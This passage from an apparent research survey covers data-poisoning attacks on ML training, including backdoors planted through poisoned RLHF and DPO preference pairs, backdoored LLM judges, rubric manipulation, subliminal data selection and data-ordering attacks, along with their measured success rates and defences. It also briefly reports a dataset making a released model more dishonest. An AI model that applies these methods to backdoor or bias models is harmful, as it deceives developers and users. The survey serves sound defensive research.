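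Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues report a successful black-box attack in Double-Cross, but their attacker could query the victim model, whereas the attacker in ALA's failed transfer test worked entirely on a substitute and had no feedback from the victim. The black-box attacker in Double-Cross never sees the model's parameters or probabilities, but sent it up to about 520,000 images while training the pattern generator. Stopping earlier did not necessarily weaken the backdoor, but it made the pattern more visible. A classifier that answers public queries is therefore exposed to the Double-Cross attack, while one that outsiders cannot query leaves them with the transfer attack, which failed in ALA's test.

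The selection rules also differ. In Double-Cross, an image qualifies if its margin is below a fixed threshold, whatever else is in the stream. In ALA, it must rank in the top 1% of a pool of images that the model had already misclassified. Poison that makes a different model moderately uncertain might pass a fixed threshold but would rarely reach the top of that ranking. Neither study tested its attack under the other's selection rule, so it isn't clear how much of the gap this explains.

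Müller and Böttinger's attack requires neither the finished model nor any queries to it, because the finished model relies mostly on a public pretrained network. Many developers build on the same few pretrained networks, so in this setting an attacker could prepare poison before the developer had trained anything. The IFD attack on fine-tuning data also worked with a smaller substitute from the same model family. Uncertainty depends on the exact position of one model's decision boundaries, which may be why it transfers less well between models than a score based on what related models have learned.

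An attacker can also avoid the acquisition function by poisoning only images that the model has already selected. Mendez found that this consistently produced more effective backdoors than poisoning images before selection, even at low poisoning rates. An outsider rarely has access to the selected images, but a company hired to label them might. If such an attacker can't change labels, the number of target-class images the model selects in each round also limits the attack. With 1% of the data poisoned, some backdoors succeeded more than 95% of the time on handwritten digits, but they were less effective on more complex images, such as those in CIFAR-10, and on larger networks.

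### Selection by novelty and diversity

Some selectors choose examples for their novelty instead of their uncertainty. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studied malware detection systems in which a separate model, the drift detector, identifies the files that differ most from the training data. One detector, CADE, measures a file's distance from the centre of each class and compares it with the median distance for known files in that class. A file counts as drifted if it is unusual for both harmful and harmless software. In most of the experiments, the 500 most drifted files went to human analysts. The developer also adds drifted files to the training set.

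The attacker in this study plants a trigger in harmless files, which analysts correctly label as harmless. These poisoned files have to look drifted, or they will not enter the training set. Later, malware that carries the same trigger has to look ordinary. If it ranks among the 500 most drifted files, an analyst will inspect it and block it, even if the classifier has passed it as harmless. The trigger therefore has to have opposite effects on the two kinds of file, which none of the image attacks required.

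The attacker prepares the trigger on substitute models built from 10% of the victim's original training data. The file must still run, so the attacker can add to its features but not remove any. In one of the two datasets, only 17 of 2,381 features were safe to change. Yang and colleagues report that some attacks that work against the classifier are less effective against the drift detector. They assumed every file added to the training set came from the attacker, so their poisoning experiments measure what happens after selection and do not give a survival rate.

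Diversity-based selectors choose records that cover different parts of the feature space, and hybrid methods combine this with uncertainty. Such a selector ought to resist Müller and Böttinger's attack, because 500 images at a single point add barely more coverage than one. It might be less effective against ALA, whose poisoned images all start from different originals. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* leaves attacks on these selectors to future work and suggests that an attacker would have to optimise distances or clusters in feature space. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expected their attack to work against selectors that use clustering, but they tested it only against margin sampling.

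The closest evidence from 2026 comes from *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026), which describes a defence against a thief who copies a commercial language model by training a smaller model on its answers. The thief saves money by using active learning, choosing questions about which the copy is most uncertain and grouping similar ones to keep the selection varied. When the service suspects a user of copying, it adds true but mostly useless information about an obscure topic, such as an obsolete medical theory, to its answers. The copy is highly uncertain about this unfamiliar topic, so the thief asks about it next. Each answer about a decoy topic then mentions three more.

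In tests with GPT-4.1 as the commercial model and Llama 3.1 8B as the copy, the decoys reduced the copy's agreement with the original by an average of 6.2% across medicine, finance and law. Grouping similar questions did not protect the thief, probably because the decoys were varied too, with 1,500 topics each in medicine and finance. This suggests that a diversity rule offers little protection when an adversary can supply many different sources of uncertainty. The decoys' effect is modest, and weaker against a thief who doesn't base new questions on earlier answers.

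## Attacks on labels, ratings and user feedback

In the SageMaker test from the last section, people labelled only the images the model was unsure about, and the model labelled the rest. An adversary who wants a record to have a particular label has to influence the person or model that assigns it. This may be the model in training, a paid annotator, a second model used as an annotator, or the users of a finished product.

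### Labels that a model gives itself

A *pseudo-label* is a label that a model assigns to an unlabelled record and then trains on. Developers use pseudo-labels in *semi-supervised learning*, where they have a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The model first learns from the labelled images, then predicts labels for the others. When its confidence in a prediction is high enough (at least 95% in one popular method), it trains on that prediction as if it were correct, which makes it more confident about similar images.

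Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed how an attacker can steer this process. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify one particular photograph of a dog as a bird. Uploading the photograph alone fails, because the model labels it correctly. The attacker therefore also uploads a chain of images that change gradually from a bird the developer has already labelled into the dog. If x′ is the bird and x* is the dog, each image in the chain is

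x_α = (1 − α)x′ + αx*,

with α rising from 0 to 1. The model soon learns the image at α = 0, which really is a bird. The next image looks almost the same, so it gets the same label, and training on it makes the model give that label to the image after it. In one run, the model recognised the first image after about ten passes through the data, and the label reached the last image at around the 80th pass. The attacker never supplies a label.

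Carlini tested three training methods on three image collections, with eight attempts for each combination. The attack succeeded 67% of the time when poison made up 0.1% of the unlabelled images (about 50 images in CIFAR-10) and 91% of the time at 0.5%. The model's ordinary accuracy did not change. An attacker who didn't know any of the labelled images needed 1% poison to succeed about half the time.

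More accurate training methods were easier to attack, probably because they learn more from unlabelled images. Extra labelled images made some methods harder to attack. Raising their number from 40 to 4,000 cut the share of attacks that succeeded on CIFAR-10 from five in eight to one in eight for one method, but the share for another stayed at seven in eight. The classifiers were small and are now old, so these figures are historical. A later paper, *The Perils of Learning from Unlabeled Data*, extended the idea to backdoors planted by an attacker who knows nothing about the training pipeline.

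Having several models vote on each pseudo-label would probably not catch the attack reliably, since it worked on all three accurate methods. A person would notice the blended images, but paying people to review every image would remove the reason for using unlabelled data. Carlini also made the intermediate images with an image generator instead of blending, and the attack still worked in nine of ten trials at a 1% poisoning rate.

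The more promising defence looks for images whose predictions move together. The model's prediction for an ordinary image depends on many others, while the prediction for a link in the chain depends mostly on its neighbours. Let Δₜ(u) be the change in the model's prediction for image u after pass t. The defence in essence computes

D(u, v) = Σₜ ‖Δₜ(u) − Δₜ₊₁(v)‖²,

which is small when v repeats u's changes one pass later. Averaged over an image's five closest neighbours, D was around 0.02 for ordinary images and below 0.0002 for every poisoned one. A cutoff between these values separated the two groups perfectly when the attack had worked. When it had failed, the defence still found all the poison but also flagged 0.1% of the clean images. The closest calls among clean images were near-duplicates, which also move together. The developer has to train twice, once to find the poison and once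 without it, and Carlini expected future attacks to get around the defence.

### How preference pairs train a model

For chatbots, the label is often a preference between two answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers use these preferences to train a *reward model*, which gives an answer a numerical score. If it gives two answers the scores R₁ and R₂, it predicts that an annotator will prefer the first with probability

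P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Training the reward model minimises −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the answer the annotator marked. If the model scores two answers 2 and 1, P is 73% for the first and 27% for the second. If the annotator marks the first answer, the loss is 0.31. If a dishonest annotator marks the second, the loss is 1.31, and training lowers the first answer's score and raises the second's. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

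*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studied an annotator who writes harmful requests containing a trigger and marks the more harmful answer as better. Without poisoning, a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs. Poisoning 0.5% of the training pairs (212 pairs) reduced this to 42.5% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger it stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack.

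Corrupting the finished chatbot was much harder and required poisoning about 5% of the data. In the last stage, the chatbot writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can't choose the answers or label them. The attack also depended on the developer using the same requests in both stages. Rando and Tramèr suggested that RLHF may resist poisoning partly because it already has to work with labels from honest annotators, who often disagree.

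Label-flipping attacks are more effective when the attacker chooses which labels to flip. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes RankPoison, an attack designed to make a chatbot write longer answers, which cost more to produce. It starts with pairs in which the annotator preferred the shorter answer and keeps those with close reward scores, because flipping a label changes the loss by exactly the gap between the scores. It then flips the labels on the pairs with the largest difference in length. With 5% of the labels flipped, the chatbot's answers were longer than a clean model's for 73.1% of requests, compared with 57.1% when the flips were random. RankPoison also did less damage to safety. A classifier rated 9.9% of the answers harmful, compared with 13.7% after random flips and 7.4% with no attack.

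### Later measurements of preference poisoning

Many developers now skip the reward model and use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned the DPO training of 22 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

In one attack, researchers rewrote the preferred answer in 3% of the pairs to mention a chosen company, politician or political issue, and added a trigger to the request. Averaged over four targets, training on this data increased how often models mentioned the target, compared with a clean model, by 0.7 to 82 percentage points depending on the model. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the Qwen2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the one with 14 billion parameters and 54 for the one with 32 billion.

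The size of the increase depended as much on the trigger as on the model. For Llama 3 8B and one of the companies, the increase was under 6 points with a trigger that fits naturally into a conversation and over 90 points with some triggers that do not. An out-of-place trigger is also easier for a reviewer to notice.

Fu and colleagues varied the share of poison from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose in a straight line with it. They concluded that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour. Their own fit suggests otherwise for the smallest amounts. For Llama 3 8B and the same company it was

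ln f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is the mention rate and r is the share of poison. With no poison, f is about 0.06%. At 0.1% poison it is only about 0.07%, while at 3% it is about 4.5%.

Their second attack swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of another dataset to lower one quality of the model's responses when the trigger was present. Depending on the model, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on an automated scale, while honesty fell by no more than 12. They also found that a variant of DPO designed to tolerate mislabelled pairs gave almost no protection. Such methods usually assume that errors are random. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions designed for a limited number of deliberate flips.

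Estimates of how much poisoned data an attack needs vary widely. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments from 2024 in which 0.5% poisoned pairs were enough to plant a harmful backdoor through direct preference optimization (DPO). In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), attacks with 10% poisoned pairs succeeded only 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% of the time on a Qwen model.

Those two models had nevertheless learned the poisoned preference. After training, they gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative in about 99% of test pairs, up from 7% or less. The paper's suggested explanation is that DPO rewards a model for the relative probability of the two answers. Suppose the attacker's answer has a probability of one in a million and the alternative one in a thousand. Training can reverse their order by making the alternative much less likely, but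 the model will still hardly ever write the attacker's answer.

An annotator who can only flip labels has less control than the attackers in most of these experiments. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that such an attacker can't create new pairs and will struggle to predict how a flip affects the finished model. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* analyses the minimum number of flips needed to produce a given behaviour.

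Some training uses no preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and a fixed rule scores them, for example by checking a result. This leaves a dishonest annotator with nothing to mislabel, but it works only where a rule can recognise a good answer, so it doesn't replace preferences about tone or safety.

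### What a second annotator catches

One defence against a dishonest annotator is to have several people rank each pair of answers. In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, the same annotator wrote each request and ranked the answers. They suggest giving these jobs to different people, so that an attacker who puts a trigger in a request can't also choose the label.

How well a majority vote works depends on how often honest annotators agree. Suppose three annotators judge each pair, and each honest one picks the better answer with probability q. If all three are honest, the majority is wrong with probability (1 − q)²(1 + 2q). If one always picks the worse answer, the majority is right only when both honest annotators pick the better one, so the error rate is 1 − q².

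| Chance that an honest annotator picks the better answer, q | Wrong verdicts, three honest annotators | Wrong verdicts, one attacker among three |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.7% | 10% |
| 75% | 16% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |

Voting works well on clear cases, such as a dangerous answer beside a safe one, but badly on the close calls that RankPoison selects. Fu and colleagues also preferred to swap answers of similar overall quality because the change is harder to spot. Two attackers working together can also decide any vote among three people.

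Checking each annotator's overall record is slow, too. If q is 75%, two honest annotators agree on 62.5% of pairs. An attacker who deliberately picks the worse answer on one pair in twenty, and is otherwise honest, agrees with honest annotators on 60.6%. Distinguishing that difference from chance with reasonable confidence would take more than 2,500 shared pairs.

Real disagreement is less random than this calculation assumes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two preference datasets and found that annotators' inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Filtering out inconsistent annotators may therefore change many labels even when nobody is attacking, and it would not remove coordinated attackers who answer consistently.

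Annotators who work under the same conditions may make the same mistakes, which reduces the effective number of independent opinions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes this problem as plausible and proposes testing for it, but does not measure it. By the usual formula, n annotators whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so five annotators with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7.

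Checks for agreement between annotators don't detect poisoning when the label is correct and the poison is in the record being labelled. In PoisonBench's first attack, the rewritten answer could still be the better of the two, so a second annotator would have no reason to disagree with the label. The Double-Cross attack on image labelling also relied on careful workers giving the correct label.

### Models as annotators

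When a language model rates the answers, an adversary can attack its training data or its written instructions. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) found that research on the security of these judges was still scarce and fragmented, but two studies have measured such attacks.

*BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) planted backdoors in a judge, a language model with 7 billion parameters that marks other models' answers out of five. The backdoor made the judge give higher marks to answers containing a trigger, which the attacker's chatbot put in all its answers. An attacker with full control of the judge's training data raised the chatbot's average mark from 1.5 to 4.9. A much weaker attacker, who could not change any marks, added the trigger only to training answers that had already earned top marks, and still inflated the score by 20%. Because those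 marks were all genuine, rechecking them would not have exposed the attack.

Tong and colleagues had more success with a different kind of redundancy, averaging the parameters of separately trained judges. This reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero, even though those judges had backdoors of their own.

In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) changed only the *rubric*, the written criteria the judge uses to choose between answers, and not the judge's parameters or the answers themselves. A developer normally tests a new rubric on a benchmark with trusted human labels, then uses it on other data. Ding and colleagues searched for rubrics that passed the benchmark but made the judge wrong more often on a chosen target dataset. The search needed only a small sample of the benchmark and target data.

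They tested four pairs of benchmark and target, using Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, as the judge. The new rubrics never lowered benchmark accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points. The table shows accuracy on the target, including a control in which they tuned the rubric only for the benchmark. The last column gives the accuracy loss that remained when three different judges voted.

| Quality judged and data | Original rubric | Tuned only to the benchmark | Attacker's rubric | Loss after a vote of three |
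|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Real | 61.9% | 60.4% | 52.4% | 5.8 points |
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Creative | 59.1% | 58.2% | 54.5% | 4.1 points |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF-RMB | 82.6% | 85.0% | 54.7% | 25.7 points |
| Harmlessness, Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 69.8% | 65.1% | 62.7% | 7.0 points |

In the third row, the attack turned a fairly good judge of harmlessness into one barely better than chance. In the fourth row, ordinary tuning accounts for 4.7 of the 7.1 points lost, so the deliberate attack added only 2.4.

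Voting among three judges recovered between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The judges' opinions are not independent if they all follow the same bad instructions. Reading the rubric may not help either, since human reviewers tended to prefer the attacker's version in blind comparisons.

Models trained on the judge's labels also performed worse. On the target data, another model picked their answers over those of a model trained with the original rubric only 40% to 42% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The attack requires permission to edit the rubric, so the main risks come from insiders and from rubrics that developers copy from elsewhere.

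### Votes from users

In the attack by Hillel and colleagues, mentioned earlier, the user controls only the requests and the votes, and so has to get the model to write the false statement some of the time but not always. An upvote has almost no effect if the model is already certain to write the statement, and there is nothing to upvote if it never does. Hillel and colleagues therefore used requests that ask the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one. GPT-5, a leading model from 2025, gave the false answer 43% of the time, but they tested only whether it would follow such requests and did not train it. They ran the training on two open models with 7 billion parameters and report results mainly for one of them, Zephyr, from 2023.

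The main tests used a simulated set of 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker, and trained the model with KTO, a method that uses individual upvotes and downvotes instead of paired comparisons. One of the false claims the attacker tried to plant was that an invented animal exists. The share of multiple-choice questions on which the model chose the false answer rose from 5% to 51%, and to 65% when the attacker's requests also included the question that other users would later ask. Scores on general tests hardly changed.

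The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. With up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them poisoned, it reverted to the answers it gave before the attack. Even with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. It was easier to make the model write insecure code, which appeared in 60% of its solutions after 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something the model already knows how to do is easier than replacing a fact.

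The training method also made a large difference. When trained with DPO on the same poisoned data, the model chose the false answer on 11% of multiple-choice questions and wrote it in 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues describe this result as comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%.

A single attacker can influence a model even when honest votes far outnumber the poisoned ones. In a test with false financial news, adding 100 poisoned ratings to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the share of times the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. Most honest votes concern other subjects, so they do little to counteract the false claim. Collecting more feedback may not help, because the new votes may not cover the same answer.

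A second person reviewing each rated conversation would catch some obvious falsehoods, but might still find an upvote reasonable because the model did what the user asked. The reviewer would have to judge whether the answer is true and whether it is safe for a model to apply what it learns from it in other conversations, rather than whether the user was satisfied.

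## Manipulating value scores, subsets and training order

An adversary can influence training without writing a false record or changing a label, by manipulating the value scores that records receive, which genuine records the developer trains on, or the order in which they are used. Most of these attacks require an insider, but they leave little or nothing wrong with any single record.

### What a value score measures

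A value score estimates how much one record helps the model. Developers can use these scores to select data, as in LESS, and researchers have proposed using them to decide how much to pay each supplier.

The *influence* of a record is the estimated change in the model's loss on a test example when the developer removes that record from training. Retraining once for every record would take too long, so the standard method estimates the change from the finished model. With n training records, removing record z changes the test loss by about

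(1/n) × g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

Here g_z is the gradient of the loss on the record, g_test is the gradient of the loss on the test example, and H measures how sharply the average training loss curves around the model's parameters. A positive result means that removing the record would raise the test loss, so the record is useful.

The *Shapley value* of a record is its average contribution over all subsets of the other records, weighting each subset size equally. For example, suppose a developer has three records, two of which, A and B, are copies of each other. The table gives the model's loss for every possible training set.

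| Records used | None | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Removing either A or B alone from the full set leaves the loss unchanged, because the other is still there, while removing C raises the loss by 0.10. An exact influence calculation would therefore give A and B scores of zero and C a score of 0.10. A developer who discarded both zero-scoring records would see the loss rise from 0.60 to 0.80.

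Adding A reduces the loss by 0.20 when added to an empty set, by 0 when added to B, by 0.20 when added to C, and by 0 when added to both. The averages for the three subset sizes are 0.20, 0.10 and 0, and A's Shapley value is their mean, 0.10. B and C also get 0.10, and the three values add up to the total reduction of 0.30.

Sharing credit this way can reward copying. Suppose two suppliers each hold one record. Either record alone reduces the loss by 0.30, and adding the other doesn't reduce it further, so each supplier gets a credit of 0.15. If the first supplier submits a second copy of its record, the three interchangeable records get 0.10 each, and that supplier's credit rises to 0.20.

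### Suppliers who raise their own scores

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, tested subtler ways for a supplier to collect more than a fair share. In their scheme, a developer retrains a model periodically on old and new data. For each validation example, the developer makes a fixed payment for each of the 100 most influential training records. A supplier's share of the payments is

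(number of times the supplier's records reach a top 100) ÷ (100 × number of validation examples).

The attacker cannot see the training data, the validation data, the model's parameters or anyone's scores. They start from real records and make small changes to the content without changing the labels.

In the *shadow attack*, the attacker knows how the developer trains the model and has access to similar data. The attacker trains several substitute models, then adjusts the records so that their gradients align more closely with those of typical validation examples. In the *outlier attack*, the attacker only needs to be able to query the previous version of the model, and changes each record until that model predicts its correct label less confidently. Records whose labels a model predicts with low confidence tend to have large gradients, so many attribution methods rate them as influential.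 Giving a record the wrong label would also lower the model's confidence in that label, but the developer would be more likely to notice, and attribution methods would probably score the record as harmful.

The attacker prepares these changes using the old model, but the developer calculates payments with the new one. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, altering one of n records changes the trained model in a way that shifts influence scores by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If most of the training data stays the same between versions, a record with a high influence score under the old model should therefore also have one under the new model.

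The table gives the attacker's share of payments before and after the changes. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker supplied 100 of about 11,000 records. TRAK is a faster attribution method designed for neural networks.

| Data | Attribution method | Shadow attack | Outlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), linear model | Influence | 0.98% → 4.77% | 0.98% → 6.31% |
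| MNIST, neural network | TRAK | 1.12% → 4.67% | 1.12% → 6.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 0.95% → 2.13% | 0.95% → 1.76% |
| A smaller set of digits | Shapley value | 1.52% → 4.35% | 1.12% → 2.18% |
| Shakespeare's text | TRAK | Not tested | 0.35% → 0.92% |

The paper's headline figure of 643% is the new share divided by the old one, so the new payment is 6.4 times the original. Random changes of the same size made almost no difference on MNIST but raised the share from 0.95% to 1.25% on CIFAR-10, so random noise might account for part of the outlier attack's gain there.

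The attacker in these experiments wants money, and the records carry no payload. But paying only for the top 100 records is similar to keeping only the top-ranked records for training, so a supplier might use the same changes to get poisoned records past an influence-based selector. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and their models were small.

### An insider who distorts the scores

The person who calculates the scores can also favour particular records. Reporting false scores is risky because real influence scores follow a fixed formula. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that an auditor who can submit test examples could detect many invented scores from their mathematical structure, even without seeing the training data. The paper's attacker therefore manipulates the model's training instead, then calculates the scores correctly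 from that model.

The attack exploits the fact that many models with similar accuracy have different influential records. The attacker starts with the honest model's parameters, θ*, and searches nearby for parameters θ′ that minimise

(average influence of the records ranked above the target) − (influence of the target).

Limiting the distance between θ′ and θ* keeps the two models similar. As the search proceeds, the chosen record moves up the ranking, while the data stays the same.

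Yadav and colleagues tested this on simple classifiers trained on features from a fixed, pretrained image network. They picked 50 training images at random from each dataset and tried to make each one the most influential record.

| Dataset | Success with at most 3 points of accuracy lost | Best success rate | Accuracy lost at best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64% | 90% | 5.7 points |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 88% | 94% | 5.4 points |
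| Caltech-101 | 74% | 85% | 3.8 points |

A cruder attack, which trained the model more often on the chosen image, never got an image to first place. With the main attack, the chosen record tended to fall in the ranking if someone recalculated the scores with different test images. Yadav and colleagues also prove that, for some datasets, no model of this type can move a particular record to the top.

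Their formula estimates the effect of giving a record more weight rather than removing it, so its sign is the reverse of the one used above. Taken literally, the highest-ranked records would increase the test loss, even though the paper treats them as valuable. This affects how a buyer should read the ranking, but the experiments still show that an insider can rearrange it.

A second attack is much simpler and affects fairness. Some developers use influence scores to reweight training data so that the next model treats different groups more equally. The attacker multiplies all the parameters of the scoring model by a positive constant. This changes no predictions for the two-class models in this test, because the sign of the model's output determines the class. But it changes the model's confidence, and therefore the gradients. If the outputs for two correctly classified records are 1 and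 3, the factor that confidence contributes to the gradient is about 6 times larger for the first. Doubling the parameters raises this ratio to about 48.

In tests on three standard datasets, this rescaling made the next model less fair, widening the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions by up to 16%. That model's accuracy stayed about the same. Yadav and colleagues suggest checking whether the scoring model minimises its training loss, as the influence formula assumes. A heavily rescaled model should fail that check.

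### Choosing only the records that support one side

An insider who controls selection can teach a model a bias using only accurate records. Suppose a company holds 1,000 accurate articles about a politician, half reporting successes and half reporting failures. If it needs only 500 for training, the insider can keep 450 about failures and 50 about successes, and a fact-checker would find no errors in any of them.

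The bias comes from the proportions. A language model learns to predict how often each kind of statement appears. If a share q of the training texts is unfavourable and the model gives unfavourable text a probability of p, its average loss is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q. Training on the whole collection would push the model towards 50% unfavourable text, while training on the insider's selection would push it towards 90%.

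The same thing can happen by accident when a developer collects legitimate material from a skewed source. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) calls this imperfect curation and describes an experiment that imitates it. The team used the chatbot Claude 3 to write 150 questions about Joe Biden and answer them as a Fox News personality might. GPT-4 confirmed that the answers were strongly negative. The team mixed the examples with harmless text from books and held back 50 questions for testing. The paper notes that any political figure would have worked as well.

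A chatbot wrote the slanted answers for the experiment, so it models a slanted source but not a deliberate choice among accurate articles. Isolating the effect of selection would require two training sets of equal size, one balanced and one slanted, drawn from the same collection of checked articles.

### Hidden preferences in ordinary data

The slant in the politician example is easy to find by counting articles. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose genuine records that teach a model a preference none of them mentions. The method, called logit-linear selection, works on preference pairs.

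The adversary first writes an instruction that would produce the target behaviour, such as telling a model that it loves owls. A scoring model then measures how much this instruction strengthens its preference for the answer the annotator chose. For a request p, preferred answer r⁺, rejected answer r⁻ and instruction s, the score is

Δ = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)].

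Suppose a pair compares two recipes. Without the instruction, the scoring model assigns the preferred recipe twice the probability of the rejected one. With the instruction, the ratio is 2.2. The pair's score is ln 2.2 − ln 2, or about 0.095, even though neither recipe mentions owls. The adversary keeps the highest-scoring pairs and discards the instruction. A second model then trains on those pairs alone.

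The explanation rests on a regularity in how language models assign probabilities. To a good approximation,

log P(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩,

where φ(s) is a list of numbers representing the instruction, ψ(p, r) is a list representing the request and answer, and the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. About 10,000 entries are enough to capture most of the pattern. In this picture, adding an instruction moves the model in a particular direction, and Δ measures how far a preference pair points the same way.

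Most pairs point only slightly towards or away from the target behaviour, but small effects in a consistent direction add up. Suppose each of 10,000 pairs moves the model 0.05 units towards the target and one unit forwards or backwards, at random, along some unrelated direction. The movement towards the target totals 500 units, while the random steps mostly cancel, typically leaving about 100. Each pair would still appear to be mainly about the unrelated subject.

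In the lecture *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, Shetty (2026), a member of the team, describes the main experiments. The team used OLMo2-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to score preference pairs from Tulu 2.5, a public collection. They removed pairs directly related to the target and then kept the top-scoring 10%. To make a model prefer an animal, they removed every pair that mentioned that animal. To make a model answer in another language, they used only English pairs.

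The models trained on these subsets showed the target behaviour without the instruction. One brought up elephants while giving advice about personal finance. Others replied in a language absent from the selected data or behaved like a power-hungry ruler.

### Transfer to other models

The adversary does not need a copy of the model that will train on the subset. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that the same selected data produced the effect in models with different architectures. The theory predicts this if models represent requests and answers similarly. In their notes on the lecture, Syla and Li (2026) explain the assumption that fine-tuning changes the model's default direction, φ, but leaves ψ roughly fixed and shared between models. They predict transfer in only some cases. The original form of subliminal learning, in which one model trains on another's outputs, works most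 reliably when both models come from the same base model.

Other researchers have found the same effect. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, selected subsets of Tulu 2.5 that made models flatter users or behave harmfully, and these effects transferred to different models. *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that training on the top 5% of a preference dataset made a 1-billion-parameter model prefer owls. The effect on the model's stories grew with the number of parameters the researchers trained, but the effect on its one-word answers about its favourite animal did not.

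The method can also select ordinary question-and-answer records, using only the change in the answer's probability. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect this to work less well, because such records are often less varied and already push the model in a common direction. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used this version as one of four ways to generate data with hidden effects. This version and the other method they took from research on subliminal learning worked better for simple preferences than for more open-ended behaviours.

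In all these experiments, the adversary controlled the whole selected subset. Someone who publishes a ready-made "best" subset of a public dataset has the same control, so the attack might not require an insider. A developer who mixed the subset with other data might weaken the effect.

Ordinary-looking data can also have such effects without an adversary. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 that turned out, after the model's release, to have made it more dishonest.

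### Why the order of training matters

An adversary who cannot choose the training records may still control their order. Training proceeds in small steps, each based on a *batch* of records, and each step starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Changing the order of the batches therefore changes the result.

Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0. Training on record 1 moves the parameter towards 1, and training on record 2 moves it towards −1. Each step covers a fraction of the remaining distance equal to the learning rate, here 0.5. If record 1 comes first, the parameter moves to 0.5 and then to −0.25. In the opposite order, it ends at +0.25. The order changes the sign of the result because the later record has more effect.

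For any η in this example, the final value is −η² in one order and +η² in the other. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore reduces the difference from 0.5 to 0.02. The general formula has the same form. With batch gradients g₁ and g₂ at the starting point, and H₂ for the curvature of the second batch's loss, two steps change the parameters by about

−η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁.

Only the second term depends on which batch came first, and an adversary can make such terms add up over thousands of steps.

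Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, tested attacks that reorder training data on small image and text classifiers. Their attacker controls something that delivers data to the training program, such as the operating system, the storage system or the code that shuffles records. In the black-box version, the attacker cannot see the model and knows nothing about the data in advance. During the first pass through the data, the attacker trains a small substitute model on the records as they arrive. From then on, the attacker sorts the records by the substitute's loss, for example from easiest to hardest.

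The team tried reordering whole batches without changing their contents, and also moving records between batches. The table gives test accuracy for four sorting rules.

| Data | No attack | Batches reordered | Records moved between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of image) | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of image) | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AG News (news articles) | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

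Reordering whole batches had no clear effect on the news classifier, but it led the image classifiers to memorise their training data instead of learning patterns that apply to new images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the training images rose from 95.5% to more than 99%, so a developer who checked only that figure would think training had gone well.

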